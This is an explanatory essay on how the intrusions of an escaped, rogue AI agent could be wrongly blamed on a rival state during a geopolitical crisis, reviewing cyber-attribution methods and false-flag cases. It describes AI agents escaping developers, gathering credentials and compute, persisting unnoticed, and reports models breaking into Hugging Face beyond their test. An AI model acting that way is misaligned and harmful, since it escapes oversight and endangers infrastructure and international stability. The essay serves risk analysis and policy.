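# Misattribution of rogue AI activity to rival states during geopolitical tension

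## What the claim says and the steps it depends on

In computer security, misattribution means blaming an intrusion on a party that neither carried it out nor ordered it. AI agents (programs that plan and act over many steps with little supervision) can now break into networks, and some researchers and commentators worry that a government in a confrontation with a rival could blame that rival for something an AI system did without orders from anyone. The rival may then be punished for an act it had no part in, and may retaliate. Meanwhile, the AI continues to do damage because attention is on the rival.

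Suppose two nuclear-armed powers are in a dispute over a blockade. An AI agent has escaped from a software company's systems, and nobody at the company has noticed anything wrong. The agent breaks into the network of an electricity company in one of the two countries, searching for passwords it could use to rent more computers, and causes a blackout as a side effect. On the ninth day of the dispute, the electricity company loses control of several substations, and its engineers find that an intruder has been inside the network for a week. No group claims the attack, and the traffic came through rented servers in four countries. The other power has the skill to carry out such an attack, and the dispute gives it an obvious motive.

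### Rogue AI and the missing sponsor

A rogue AI is an AI system taking harmful actions that no person or state ordered and that its developer does not control at the time. This definition sets a lower bar than some of the literature because the loss of control can be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the related term "loss of control" only for systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions, found no consensus and proposed three grades. In a "deviation", the harm is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with harm up to and including human extinction. A rogue AI may belong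 to any of these grades. An agent that its developer switches off the next morning is probably a deviation, but a government under pressure may already have named a culprit by then.

An agent that a spy agency or ransomware gang deliberately sends into a network is a tool, however little its owners supervise it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI from openly available traces, makes the same distinction between loss of control and malicious use. Some cases are harder to classify. Robert Wright, in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, notes that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face, in an incident that came to light in July 2026, were still working on the test their overseers had set. They still count as rogue under the definition above because nobody had asked them to break in.

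Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an act. It has three levels: the machine or system used, the operator who directed it, and the sponsor, meaning the government or organisation on whose behalf the operator acted. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) illustrates the difference with an invented case. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which someone has hijacked from a computer in Greece. The hijacker is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group whose boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service. An investigator can trace the machines to Greece, but needs other evidence to show that George was at the keyboard, and identifying him still doesn't establish whom he was working for. Lin thinks one could plausibly blame Greece,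 China, the gang or Russia, and that choosing among them is partly a political judgment.

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies a similar scheme, with technical, operational and command levels, to AI-initiated operations between states. A finding at one level does not entail a finding at another.

If a rogue AI takes George's place, the machine is still in Greece, but the operator is the AI itself and there is no sponsor. An investigator can't see directly that the sponsor is missing. The investigator can see servers in one country, a model that perhaps came from a laboratory in another, and a password that first leaked through a gang in a third. All of these facts can be true, and each suggests a sponsor.

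Investigators can identify a human intruder through friends or an employer, but Bollinger and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no ideology, associates or communications network to trace. It does have what they call a lineage: the laboratory that built it, the training that shaped it and the deployment that gave it room to act. Investigators can trace this lineage early on, but doing so becomes harder as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. If they spend the first days of a crisis pursuing a foreign intelligence service, they may miss the period when the true source is easiest to find.

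Sometimes the blamed state will have built the agent. Lin's naval comparison fits this case. In it, a missile from a warship of the fictional state of Elbonia damages an American warship in peacetime. Washington would hold Elbonia responsible, and Elbonia would have to show that the captain had acted alone, for instance by prosecuting him or by opening his orders and message traffic to inspection. A state whose military agent had escaped could try something similar with the agent's instructions and logs, if it were willing to expose them. A state with no connection to the agent has no such records and can only deny involvement, which a guilty state would also do.

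### The chain

Written out in order, the claim needs all of the following to happen:

1. Somebody notices the act.
2. The victim judges it hostile and rules out a malfunction.
3. The victim's government blames a state.
4. It punishes that state.
5. The punished state answers, and the exchange escalates, with each side raising its intensity or scope in turn.
6. All the while the AI's activity continues, and nobody recognises it for what it is.

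Any of these can fail. Lin observes that an investigation starts only when there is a clue that something has gone wrong, and clues may surface only long after the event. Odd computer behaviour also often has an ordinary cause, such as a bug or a user's mistake. Lin distinguishes an attack from an accident by whether somebody intended the harm, a test that fits a rogue AI badly because its intrusion is purposeful but no human intended it. Investigators who find stolen passwords and wiped records will presume malice, as would usually be correct with any other kind of intruder.

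The government may also not blame the rival state. It may suspect criminals instead, or the AI's developer may come forward, as OpenAI did over Hugging Face. The rival may turn out to be a victim of the same intruder, since an agent that takes no side has no reason to spare either. A government that privately suspects a state may still decline to accuse it, because public attribution (openly naming the responsible party) is a political decision as well as a finding. Even after an accusation, the punishment may be so mild that the other side does not respond.

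The probabilities of the first five steps multiply. If each step had a 50% chance once the one before it had happened (a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic), the chance of reaching mutual retaliation would be about 3%. The AI's activity, however, can continue without any accusation or retaliation. An intrusion that nobody notices can't lead to war in this way, but it is the best outcome for an AI that is gathering passwords and computers. The claim therefore combines two harms, conflict between states and late recognition of the AI, and evidence against the first does little to rule out the second.

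Blaming a rival state is only one of the mistakes on offer.

| What happened | Whom investigators blame | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI did it | A rival state | An innocent state faces punishment; the AI carries on |
| A rogue AI did it | Criminals | Police hunt for people who do not exist; relations between states are undisturbed; the AI carries on |
| A state did it | A rogue AI | The state escapes punishment; a developer falls under suspicion |
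| A rogue AI did it | No one, because the case stays open or nobody noticed | No response; the AI carries on |

Whom a government blames strongly affects how it responds. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a crisis exercise in which participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they believed responsible. The case of a state hiding behind a rogue AI deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it exposes a drawback of the obvious remedy, which is for governments to take seriously the possibility that an AI acted alone. The readier they are to believe this, the better the excuse works for a state that gave the order, and an AI, unlike a rogue captain, cannot be put on trial.

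### Who has raised the risk

Cold War strategists used the term catalytic nuclear war for a third party setting two nuclear powers against each other, and many considered it unworkable. Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argued that digital technology was making it more plausible. Johnson's third party acts deliberately, but a rogue AI could provoke the same reaction without any aim involving either country. Like Johnson, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is concerned with human attackers. It warns that AI-assisted attacks on power grids and water systems may be harder to trace, and that this raises the risk of escalation between great powers.

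Dubber and Lazar (2025) examine the uncontrolled agent itself in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They expect rivalry to push states into fielding autonomous cyber-weapons before testing them fully, and they expect those weapons to target electricity, fuel and water, because threatening such services is a potent means of coercion. An escaped weapon could copy itself across many networks and become active only intermittently, a "persistent, low-visibility presence". They worry about losing the agent and failing to find it again, and do not discuss who would be blamed for its attacks. But it follows from their account that an escaped weapon would go on attacking the things an enemy state would attack, which would make its attacks very hard to tell apart from that state's.

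Governments are poorly prepared to consider that an AI may have acted on its own. Defence planning concentrates on human opponents, whether states or smaller groups, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) calls its omission of self-directed AI a blind spot. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, RAND's Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments have no shared framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for treating one as an emergency. An official who concludes that a foreign state is responsible can use sanctions lists, military plans and embassies, but has much less to work with after concluding that an AI acted alone.

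The worst outcome would involve nuclear weapons. Some of the satellites and networks that carry nuclear commands also serve conventional forces, and a rogue agent would have little reason to avoid them. A state that found an intruder there during a standoff might take the intrusion for preparation for a disarming first strike, and might have very little time to discover the mistake. American commanders have rated the cyber threat to their present nuclear command systems as small because the old equipment has few connections to other systems, but modernisation is adding more.

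NonZero published the most explicit statement of the chain a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In Wright's scenario, a non-state group uses an AI agent to take down part of the American power grid, influential hawks blame China on circumstantial evidence, and a rash president orders a similar attack on China. China retaliates, and the conflict escalates to missiles. The attacker in this scenario is still human. If it were a rogue AI, investigators would also lack the boasts, demands and informers that often give a group away. Wright does not expect any of this within a year or two, and argues only that even a small chance of nuclear war justifies effort to prevent it.

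Two readers of an earlier version objected. Shashank Joshi of the Economist doubted that the United States would wrongly blame China for such an attack, and added that retaliation in cyberspace has tended to stay limited. Another reader, whom Wright does not name, said that officials unsure whether China or a rogue AI had cut the power would not jump to a conclusion. Wright replies that both objections assume a president who hires honest analysts and listens to them. That is a fair point, but it shows that wrong blame is possible without showing that it is likely, and it does not address Joshi's evidence about limited retaliation.

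### Why tension matters

A government could blame the wrong state even without a crisis. Tension matters first because it supplies a suspect. When there is no sponsor to identify and the other evidence is thin, investigators rely more on what they already believe about a rival, and the same intrusion can look like a blunder or an attack depending on whose software they think it was. NonZero quotes Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, as saying of the Hugging Face break-in: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare."

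Tension also shortens the time for checking. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The report was false, as Johnson recounts in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. Israel's defence ministry then called the story fictitious. The episode shows that a mistake of this kind can end with little harm when the accused party quickly denies the report and the other side believes the denial.

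That is harder when the two sides have stopped talking. Washington and Moscow extended their crisis communications to cyber incidents in 2013, but in November 2024 the Kremlin said their hotline was not in use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which deals mainly with proxy wars, warns that AI may speed up escalation until diplomacy cannot keep up. Fear of war can make leaders careful as well as hasty, though, and the paper concedes that Cold War leaders managed to de-escalate under great pressure. It also concedes that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

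In a bad crisis, these pressures would occur together. Suspicion makes a wrong accusation more likely, haste makes it more likely that the accused is punished before anyone has checked, and a lack of communication between governments makes it harder for the accused to stop the exchange. Estimating the probability of each step separately from peacetime cases and multiplying them could therefore give too low a figure for a standoff like the one over the blockade.

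## How investigators work out who is behind an intrusion

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), which later writers on attribution often start from, argues that investigators reduce uncertainty bit by bit and seldom reach a plain yes or no. They do technical work to establish how the intruder got in, operational work to piece together what sort of campaign it was and what sort of attacker ran it, and strategic work to work out who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one stage to the next, because a log file can show how somebody entered a network but not what they wanted. Identifying the sponsor, which matters most to a government, therefore depends most on judgment.

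### From an alarm to a cluster

An investigation usually begins with an "indicator of compromise", a trace of malicious activity such as an internet address that earlier attackers used, the digital fingerprint of a harmful program, or a sequence of actions that matches a previous intruder's. Companies scan for these traces automatically because inspecting every computer closely costs too much, and the scans work best against intruders who have already been caught elsewhere. Rid and Buchanan note that intelligence reports or the political situation can also lead officials to suspect an attack before any technical alarm.

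Investigators next collect logs, the contents of computer memory and any software the intruder left behind, and reconstruct the commands it issued. Much of this evidence may be gone, since the tools used in a break-in are often short-lived, according to Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary*. The effort put into an investigation also depends on the damage, and a company or agency may ignore or only partly investigate a breach that seems to have done no harm. An AI agent collecting passwords would therefore probably get little attention until it caused obvious damage, such as a power outage.

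Analysts then group related activity into a cluster. They often use the Diamond Model, which breaks an intrusion into adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim, as TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* explains. The adversary is usually unknown at first. If two intrusions share a server and an unusual tool, analysts may treat them as the work of one group and give it a label such as APT1 long before they know who is in it. Companies group activity differently, so one firm may count two campaigns where another counts one. Many defenders can stop at this stage. DomainTools' *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution* places this work at the "behavioral" end of a scale, where analysts rely on technical traces such as malware and logs, which are often enough to protect a network.

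A mistake in clustering can lead analysts to blame the wrong state, though. If earlier investigators have tied a cluster to the rival's intelligence service, analysts who assign the blackout to that cluster are also blaming the rival, even though nobody has examined whether the rival sponsored the operator in this case.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

Analysts decide who is behind a cluster by weighing several kinds of evidence against each other. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* lists the victim, the intent behind the targeting, tradecraft (an intruder's characteristic methods and habits), tools, traces of identity, and infrastructure, all of which can mislead.

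Infrastructure means the servers and internet addresses an intruder works through. Reusing them saves money and effort, so a single server can link two operations. When the United States indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army in 2014, prosecutors cited the officers' use of particular domain name servers. But an intruder may own, rent or hijack a server. A rented server can leave registration records with the rental company, while a hijacked one may only identify another victim.

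Shared code is strong evidence when the code is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had also written an espionage program called Duqu, because the two shared key modules that were not in wide circulation. Other code turns up in so many break-ins that investigators can't use it to identify an intruder. The security company FireEye has described "digital quartermasters" who supply the same software to several hacking groups, so a match may lead to the supplier rather than the intruder.

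Analysts study attackers' tradecraft because it lasts longer than their tools. Attackers can swap one program for another in an afternoon, but they tend to stick with a way of working they know, which Dark Reading considers harder to change wholesale. Analysts also ask who could have carried out the operation. Stuxnet required details of the Iranian centrifuges that were very hard to get, and probably a set of the same machines for testing, which ruled out nearly everyone except a few governments.

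Working hours and language help investigators work out where an intruder is based. According to the 2014 indictment, the Chinese officers had set the machines they hacked to check in for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. The Russian firm Kaspersky found Spanish slang in an espionage program called Careto, including a rude phrase in the name of an encryption key, and thought a non-native speaker was unlikely to have used it. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted false evidence. Analysts still use such clues, mostly to corroborate what they already suspect, but false clues do the most harm when used this way.

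The choice of victim can hint at who is behind an intrusion, but it is ambiguous evidence. Stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence agency. One espionage program exposed in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Damage is harder to interpret, because intruders sometimes break things they meant only to look at. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a small power cut, which they say could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. The same three explanations are open to the engineers in the blockade dispute, and their government would respond to each very differently.

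### From operator to sponsor

The best public evidence about operators has come from their carelessness. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, tracked an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration records connected the name to a man called Chen Ping, who had an online photo album with a folder labelled "office". Details in the photos, including military hats, led Hartley to a building in Shanghai that housed a Chinese army unit, so the malware was linked to a government through a real person.

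Without such a slip, investigators need sources outside the hacked network. Intelligence officers call the range of sources they can bring to a case "aperture". Rid and Buchanan illustrate its value with Moonlight Maze, a large series of break-ins at American government agencies, contractors and universities that came to light in 1998. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI. Military intelligence joined in early 1999 and added intercepted communications, human informants and even old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. With these sources, investigators attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, which they had not been able to do from the forensic traces alone.

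Secret intelligence also has weaknesses. An informant can lie, and an analyst can misread an intercepted call. Less obviously, agencies collect most heavily on the states they already regard as threats, so when they search their files for a culprit, they have far more material on the rival than on anyone else.

Even a correctly identified operator may have no state sponsor. In *Honing Cyber Attribution*, Canfil (2016) studied when states hand cyber operations to outsiders and concluded that state backing is likely in a much narrower set of conditions than people usually assume.

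### Confidence is not probability

Intelligence agencies give a judgment both a probability, which is how likely it is to be true, and a confidence level (low, moderate or high), which describes how well supported it is. ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), a declassified report from the office that oversees American intelligence, treats the two separately and does not derive its likelihoods from statistics. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts ODNI's scale, reserves high confidence for judgments backed by sound argument and consistent, good reporting from several sources, with few gaps.

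A judgment can be "probable" even when the evidence is poor. In 2017 the WannaCry program locked computers around the world and demanded ransom. The security firm Intel 471 publicly named North Korea as the most likely culprit, but with low confidence. The firm's *Being a Cyber Threat Intelligence Analyst* describes how its staff kept looking for criminals who might have done it instead. Continuing to look is sensible when confidence is low, but it is harder for a government to do so after it has punished somebody.

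The two scales are not fully independent. A US National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released in 2024, illustrates this with two forecasts about the invasion of a fictional country. It accepts a forecast that an invasion is probable, made with moderate confidence, but rejects one that an invasion is almost certain, made with low confidence, because nobody should be that sure on such weak support. The paper harshly criticises actual practice. American agencies agree on the three levels of confidence but not on the criteria for them. All look mainly at the quality of sources, while some also count assumptions or consider the chance of deception. Many products seem to default to "moderate", and senior officials have complained that they cannot tell what the labels mean.

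In the blackout case, an analyst might write that the rival probably did it, but with low confidence, because the motive is obvious and the other evidence is weak. If that qualification is lost before the assessment reaches the president, the president will read that the rival probably did it without learning how weak the evidence is.

### Going public

Kuehn (2023), in *Whodunit in Cyberspace*, notes that states often keep their conclusions private. An announcement can expose a secret source or invite a reply from the accused, but it can also warn other possible victims and show that the accuser considers the act unacceptable. A political accusation does not settle the legal question. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) distinguishes technical and political attribution from legal attribution, which assigns an act to a state and is one of the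 requirements for holding that state in breach of international law.

Governments publish little of the evidence and reasoning behind their accusations. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official accusations, 109 of them American, 32 German, 17 Australian and 6 Japanese. Only some mentioned evidence, and only a few gave a confidence level or a likelihood. Officials can even imply an accusation by mentioning an attack and a country close together. In October 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described Shamoon, a program that had disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and a few paragraphs later brought up Iran's activities in cyberspace. He offered no evidence connecting the two, but newspapers widely reported the speech as an accusation.

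None of this means that governments usually get attribution wrong. Egloff points out in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at it and that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity, contrary to the common belief that hackers are untraceable. Attribution takes time, as these well-known cases show.

| Operation | Starting point | Later step | Gap |
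|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Earliest known version, November 2005 | Discovery of the main program, July 2010 | 4 years 8 months |
| Shamoon | Attack on Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | Panetta's hint at Iran, October 2012 | About 2 months |
| Chinese army Unit 61398 | Report by the security firm Mandiant, February 2013 | US indictment, May 2014 | 15 months |
| Democratic National Committee | Private firms blame Russia, summer and early autumn 2016 | Official US statement, 7 October 2016 | Weeks to months |
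| Viasat satellite network | Attack at the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | US blames Russia, May 2022 | Over 2 months |

The first row shows how long an intrusion can stay hidden, and the rest show how long accusation takes. The two American statements on the Democratic National Committee and Viasat come from Kuehn's paper and from *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, which adds that the 2016 statement included no supporting evidence. Officials may well have known the answer weeks before they spoke, so the gaps may overstate how long investigation takes, but they are still very long compared with a nine-day-old blockade. Rid and Buchanan warn that in serious cases political events may outpace the investigation, and that less time means worse attribution.

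### The same evidence with nobody at the keyboard

If the intruder in the electricity company is a rogue AI, some of this evidence won't exist. There is no human operator like Chen Ping, whose photo album can be found, and no pattern of lunch breaks and weekends in the activity. No one ordered the operation, so there is no order to intercept. Investigators used to waiting for a human slip could wait a long time, although an AI agent may well make other kinds of mistakes.

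More of the evidence survives but misleads, because an AI agent works with materials that people made. It may pass through a server that a criminal gang hijacked last year, which makes the server's history part of the evidence. It may use public hacking tools, which many groups share. If it writes new code, it draws on human-written code in its training data, so the result could resemble a known group's style or contain comments in that group's language. Investigators would then see something close to a false flag (an operation that plants evidence against someone else), even though nobody meant to deceive them.

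Several rules of thumb for identifying states also become less reliable when the intruder may be an AI agent. Stuxnet's sophistication was good evidence of a government because, in 2010, only governments could assemble the people and equipment to build it. An agent can carry out a skilled break-in without an institution behind it, so sophistication alone is now weaker evidence. So is patience. Dark Reading observes that state-backed intruders can linger in a network, whereas criminals lose money by waiting. An agent has no wages to pay, so it can linger too, and a week of its quiet activity inside an electricity company would look like the work of an intelligence service.

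Human operators normally react to publicity, which gives investigators another clue. Those behind Careto shut down their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report, and APT1, the Chinese group that Mandiant exposed in 2013, went quiet for 41 days. An AI agent that ignored the news would carry on as before. Analysts might take this as a sign of a Chinese operation, since Rid and Buchanan describe intrusions from China as unusually persistent even after exposure.

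These errors would tend to point to the same wrong culprit, which could make analysts overconfident, because high confidence rests partly on consistent reporting from several sources. If an AI agent took over one gang's server and tools, both would point to that gang, and an analyst might count them as two independent confirmations even though they have a single cause.

AI agents can leave evidence that human intruders don't. An agent can issue more commands, and issue them faster, than any human team could by hand. Its goals may also look odd for a state, as the search for passwords does in the blockade case. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, November 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents that used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. This suggests that investigators can often recognise an agent. But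 people were behind all of these campaigns. Recognising an agent answers the question about the machine and perhaps the one about the operator, but it doesn't show whether a state sponsored the intrusion. When tensions are high, officials might take "an AI did this" to mean "the rival's AI did this".

Provider logs, an AI developer's records of what its models were asked and what they did, come closest to settling who was behind an intrusion. Anthropic and Google have used their own records and monitoring to expose hacking campaigns with human sponsors. If a rogue agent broke into an electricity company, the logs might show that a customer had asked for a routine software job and that nobody had requested the break-in. Forensic work at the company could not show this, and provider logs are the only evidence on the list that can directly support a finding that there was no sponsor.

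Investigators may also be unable to get the AI developer's log of the session. Somebody has to guess which developer to ask, and the developer has to find the right session and be willing to hand over the log, possibly to a foreign government that is looking for someone to punish. A model whose weights are public can run on almost any suitable computer, and when it runs outside the developer's systems, the developer has no log. If the developer is in the rival state, its logs may show exactly what happened, but the victim may refuse to believe them.

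### When secret sources find nothing

One objection is that this list leans too heavily on forensics, since great powers also have spies and intercepts. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can gather a wide enough range of evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. The Cipher Brief's *False Flags in Cyberspace* argues that false flags often aim at public opinion because intelligence services can look beyond the technical evidence. On this view, Washington or Beijing would soon learn that the other had not ordered the attack.

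If a rival state ordered the blackout, a well-placed source may be able to give an intelligence agency the order, which would come close to solving the case. If the rival didn't order it, there is no order to find, and the agency has to draw a conclusion from finding nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the agency would have been to find an order if one existed.

Let *p* be the probability that the rival is guilty before the search, and *d* the probability that the search would find an order if the rival were guilty. Assuming the agency never finds an order that does not exist, the probability of guilt after an empty search is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). In an illustrative example, the agency starts with a suspicion of 80%. If it has poor access and would find a guilty rival's order only 20% of the time, an empty search lowers the suspicion to about 76%.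 If it would find the order 60% of the time, the suspicion falls to about 62%, and if it would find the order 95% of the time, to about 17%.

Very good access would therefore clear an innocent state, and the objection holds for a government that has it. But *d* is probably low in the first days, when sources have had little time to report, and a state planning to black out a rival's cities would share the order with only a few people. Analysts who find nothing can always attribute that to good secrecy, sometimes correctly.

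An agency can attribute an intrusion more reliably if it looks for signs of innocence as well as guilt. If the rival's leaders did not order the blackout, they may be asking their own services whether somebody exceeded instructions, or checking their own power stations for the same intruder. Intercepting communications about those efforts would be far stronger evidence of innocence than silence. But this requires access at the top of the rival government and an analyst willing to believe that the confusion is real.

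## Intrusions that planted evidence against someone else

In the blackout case, all the misleading clues could arise by accident. Human hackers have also planted such clues on purpose, and the known cases show how long false evidence can fool professionals and what eventually exposes it. Governments have staged incidents to justify wars, but most of these hackers seem to have wanted only to hide their identities.

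### Ways to mislead an investigator

*Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, 2016) collected examples that researchers had until then mostly discussed in private. It grouped them under language, tasking, hacktivism and blame shifting. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade both worked at Kaspersky, the firm that exposed Careto.

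False language clues are the easiest to plant. Cloud Atlas, a group that spied mainly on Russian officials, left Arabic text in its malware for BlackBerry phones and Hindi characters in the Android version. Such conflicting clues hide an intruder without framing anyone in particular. They may also be accidental, since the group could have borrowed code from several places.

"Tasking", the choice of victims, is harder to fake but can still confuse analysts. A group called Wild Neutron broke into law firms, Bitcoin companies, healthcare companies and a jihadist web forum. Researchers could find no single interest that explained these targets and concluded that the group was probably made up of mercenaries with several clients. A rogue AI that broke in wherever it could find passwords might leave a similarly incoherent list of victims, which analysts could also attribute to mercenaries.

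Some state hackers invent an activist group to claim their attacks. Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers link to North Korea, attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 under the name "Guardians of Peace". The name had no history before the attack and disappeared afterwards, so few people believed for long that the group was real.

Blame shifting, or planting traces of another state's hackers, comes closest to the danger in a crisis. The makers of Duqu 2.0, the successor to the Stuxnet-related espionage program Duqu, put "ugly.gorilla" in their code, the nickname of one of the Chinese officers the United States had indicted in 2014. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade call Chinese authorship ridiculous, partly because whoever wrote Duqu 2.0 needed the original Duqu code. Other hackers, who spied on Peruvian institutions in 2015, signed their malware with a stolen certificate that Stuxnet had also used.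 The certificate had expired years earlier, so its only plausible use was to mislead.

In November 2012, the Russian espionage group Turla misled investigators at a European victim. The victim had grown suspicious and called in its incident responders, but left the infected system online. When Turla noticed the responders, it installed a rare Chinese program called Quarian, which contacted servers in Beijing, and then removed its own malware. The responders spent many hours investigating Quarian and assumed the attackers were Chinese.

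### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a self-spreading program that researchers called Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline. It also disabled ski gates and lifts at a nearby resort. Its most damaging component was a wiper, a program that destroys files.

Security companies soon found clues pointing to several suspects. Cisco's security research group, Talos, reviewed the clues later that month and found most of them weak. Another firm, Intezer, had shown that 18.5% of the code matched a password-stealing tool of the Chinese group APT3, but APT3 had based that tool on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. Some of the methods resembled those of NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017 that Britain had just blamed on Russia. The wiper also resembled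 one that Lazarus had used, and both overwrote only the beginning of large files, but published reports had already described the earlier wiper in detail.

On 13 February, Kaspersky found evidence that looked much stronger. When a programmer builds a Windows program with Microsoft's standard tools, the linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one file, writes a small block of data called the "Rich header" near the start. It lists the tools used, their build numbers and how many pieces each produced. The combination can be distinctive enough to work as a fingerprint. According to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, the wiper's header completely matched Lazarus components and no other file known to the company, clean or malicious.

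The match was persuasive because the header is obscure. Microsoft has never documented it, and a forger would have to know it exists and expect an investigator to check it. The match was also consistent with the similarities in the code, and North Korea was an obvious suspect for an attack on South Korea.

Kaspersky's researchers still had doubts. North Korean sabotage seemed odd because Kim Jong-un's sister was attending the opening ceremony. Lazarus also normally protected its hidden programs with passwords of 30 or more characters, while Olympic Destroyer used "123". The researchers found that the header did not match the rest of the file. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces.

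To test this, Kaspersky rebuilt almost the same program with the 2010 tools. The new program's header listed 72 pieces of C and C++ code from the 2010 compilers. The wiper's header listed none because someone had copied it from a Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another version of the wiper, uploaded to a malware-scanning service from France on the day of the attack. It had a genuine header and skipped the original's one-hour delay before shutting computers down. If its timestamp is right, the attackers built it less than two hours after they hit the hotels. Kaspersky thinks they were rushing to cause disruption before the ceremony and forgot to add the forged header.

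Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) records that the company published its finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. "We have 100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group," its researcher Igor Soumenkov said in Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game*. This cleared North Korea but did not identify the attackers. Their hosting and network services resembled those of a Russian group, Sofacy, and Kaspersky wondered whether somebody was framing Sofacy too.

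American officials apparently knew more. Before Kaspersky went public, the Washington Post had cited two unnamed officials who blamed Russian military spies. Kaspersky dismissed that report as unverifiable. In October 2020, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced charges against officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment also accuses the hackers of making the code look like Lazarus's work. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) put the probability that the GRU was responsible at 95% or more. This supports the Cipher Brief's argument that intelligence services can identify an attacker despite planted technical evidence, although two years and eight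 months passed before the governments officially blamed the GRU.

### The CyberCaliphate at TV5Monde

On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French international broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist propaganda on its website and social media accounts. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and claimed to support Islamic State, which France was then fighting in Iraq. The French government called the hack a "terrorist attack", according to The Independent's *TV5Monde hack*.

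The planted evidence was little more than the CyberCaliphate's name and some propaganda. The CyberCaliphate seemed more real than the groups that Lazarus invented for a single attack because, since December 2014, it had hijacked an American newspaper's mobile app and US Central Command's Twitter account.

About two months later, a French judicial source said that investigators now leaned towards Russian hackers. The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015) reports that the CyberCaliphate's website was in the same block of internet addresses as Sofacy's servers and used the same domain name server. FireEye and another security company, Trend Micro, examined malware from the station and recognised it as Sofacy's. FireEye added the weaker clue that someone had typed the code on a Cyrillic keyboard during Russian working hours. Rik Ferguson of Trend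 Micro thought that Russians and genuine Islamic State sympathisers might both have hacked the station, but FireEye and the judicial source rejected this.

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI needed months to analyse the intrusion. *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (2017), a summary of a talk by the agency, says its staff copied about 13 terabytes of data from disks, memory and other devices. They found that the intruder had first got in on 23 January and had left a widely available remote-control program on one machine. They took the program for a decoy but could not explain why the intruder never ran it. Russia's reason for posing as Islamic State is also unknown, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*.

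Britain listed the CyberCaliphate among names associated with the GRU in *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* (2018). The French Foreign Ministry (2025) formally blamed the GRU for the sabotage in April 2025, ten years after it happened.

### Turla and the Iranian tools

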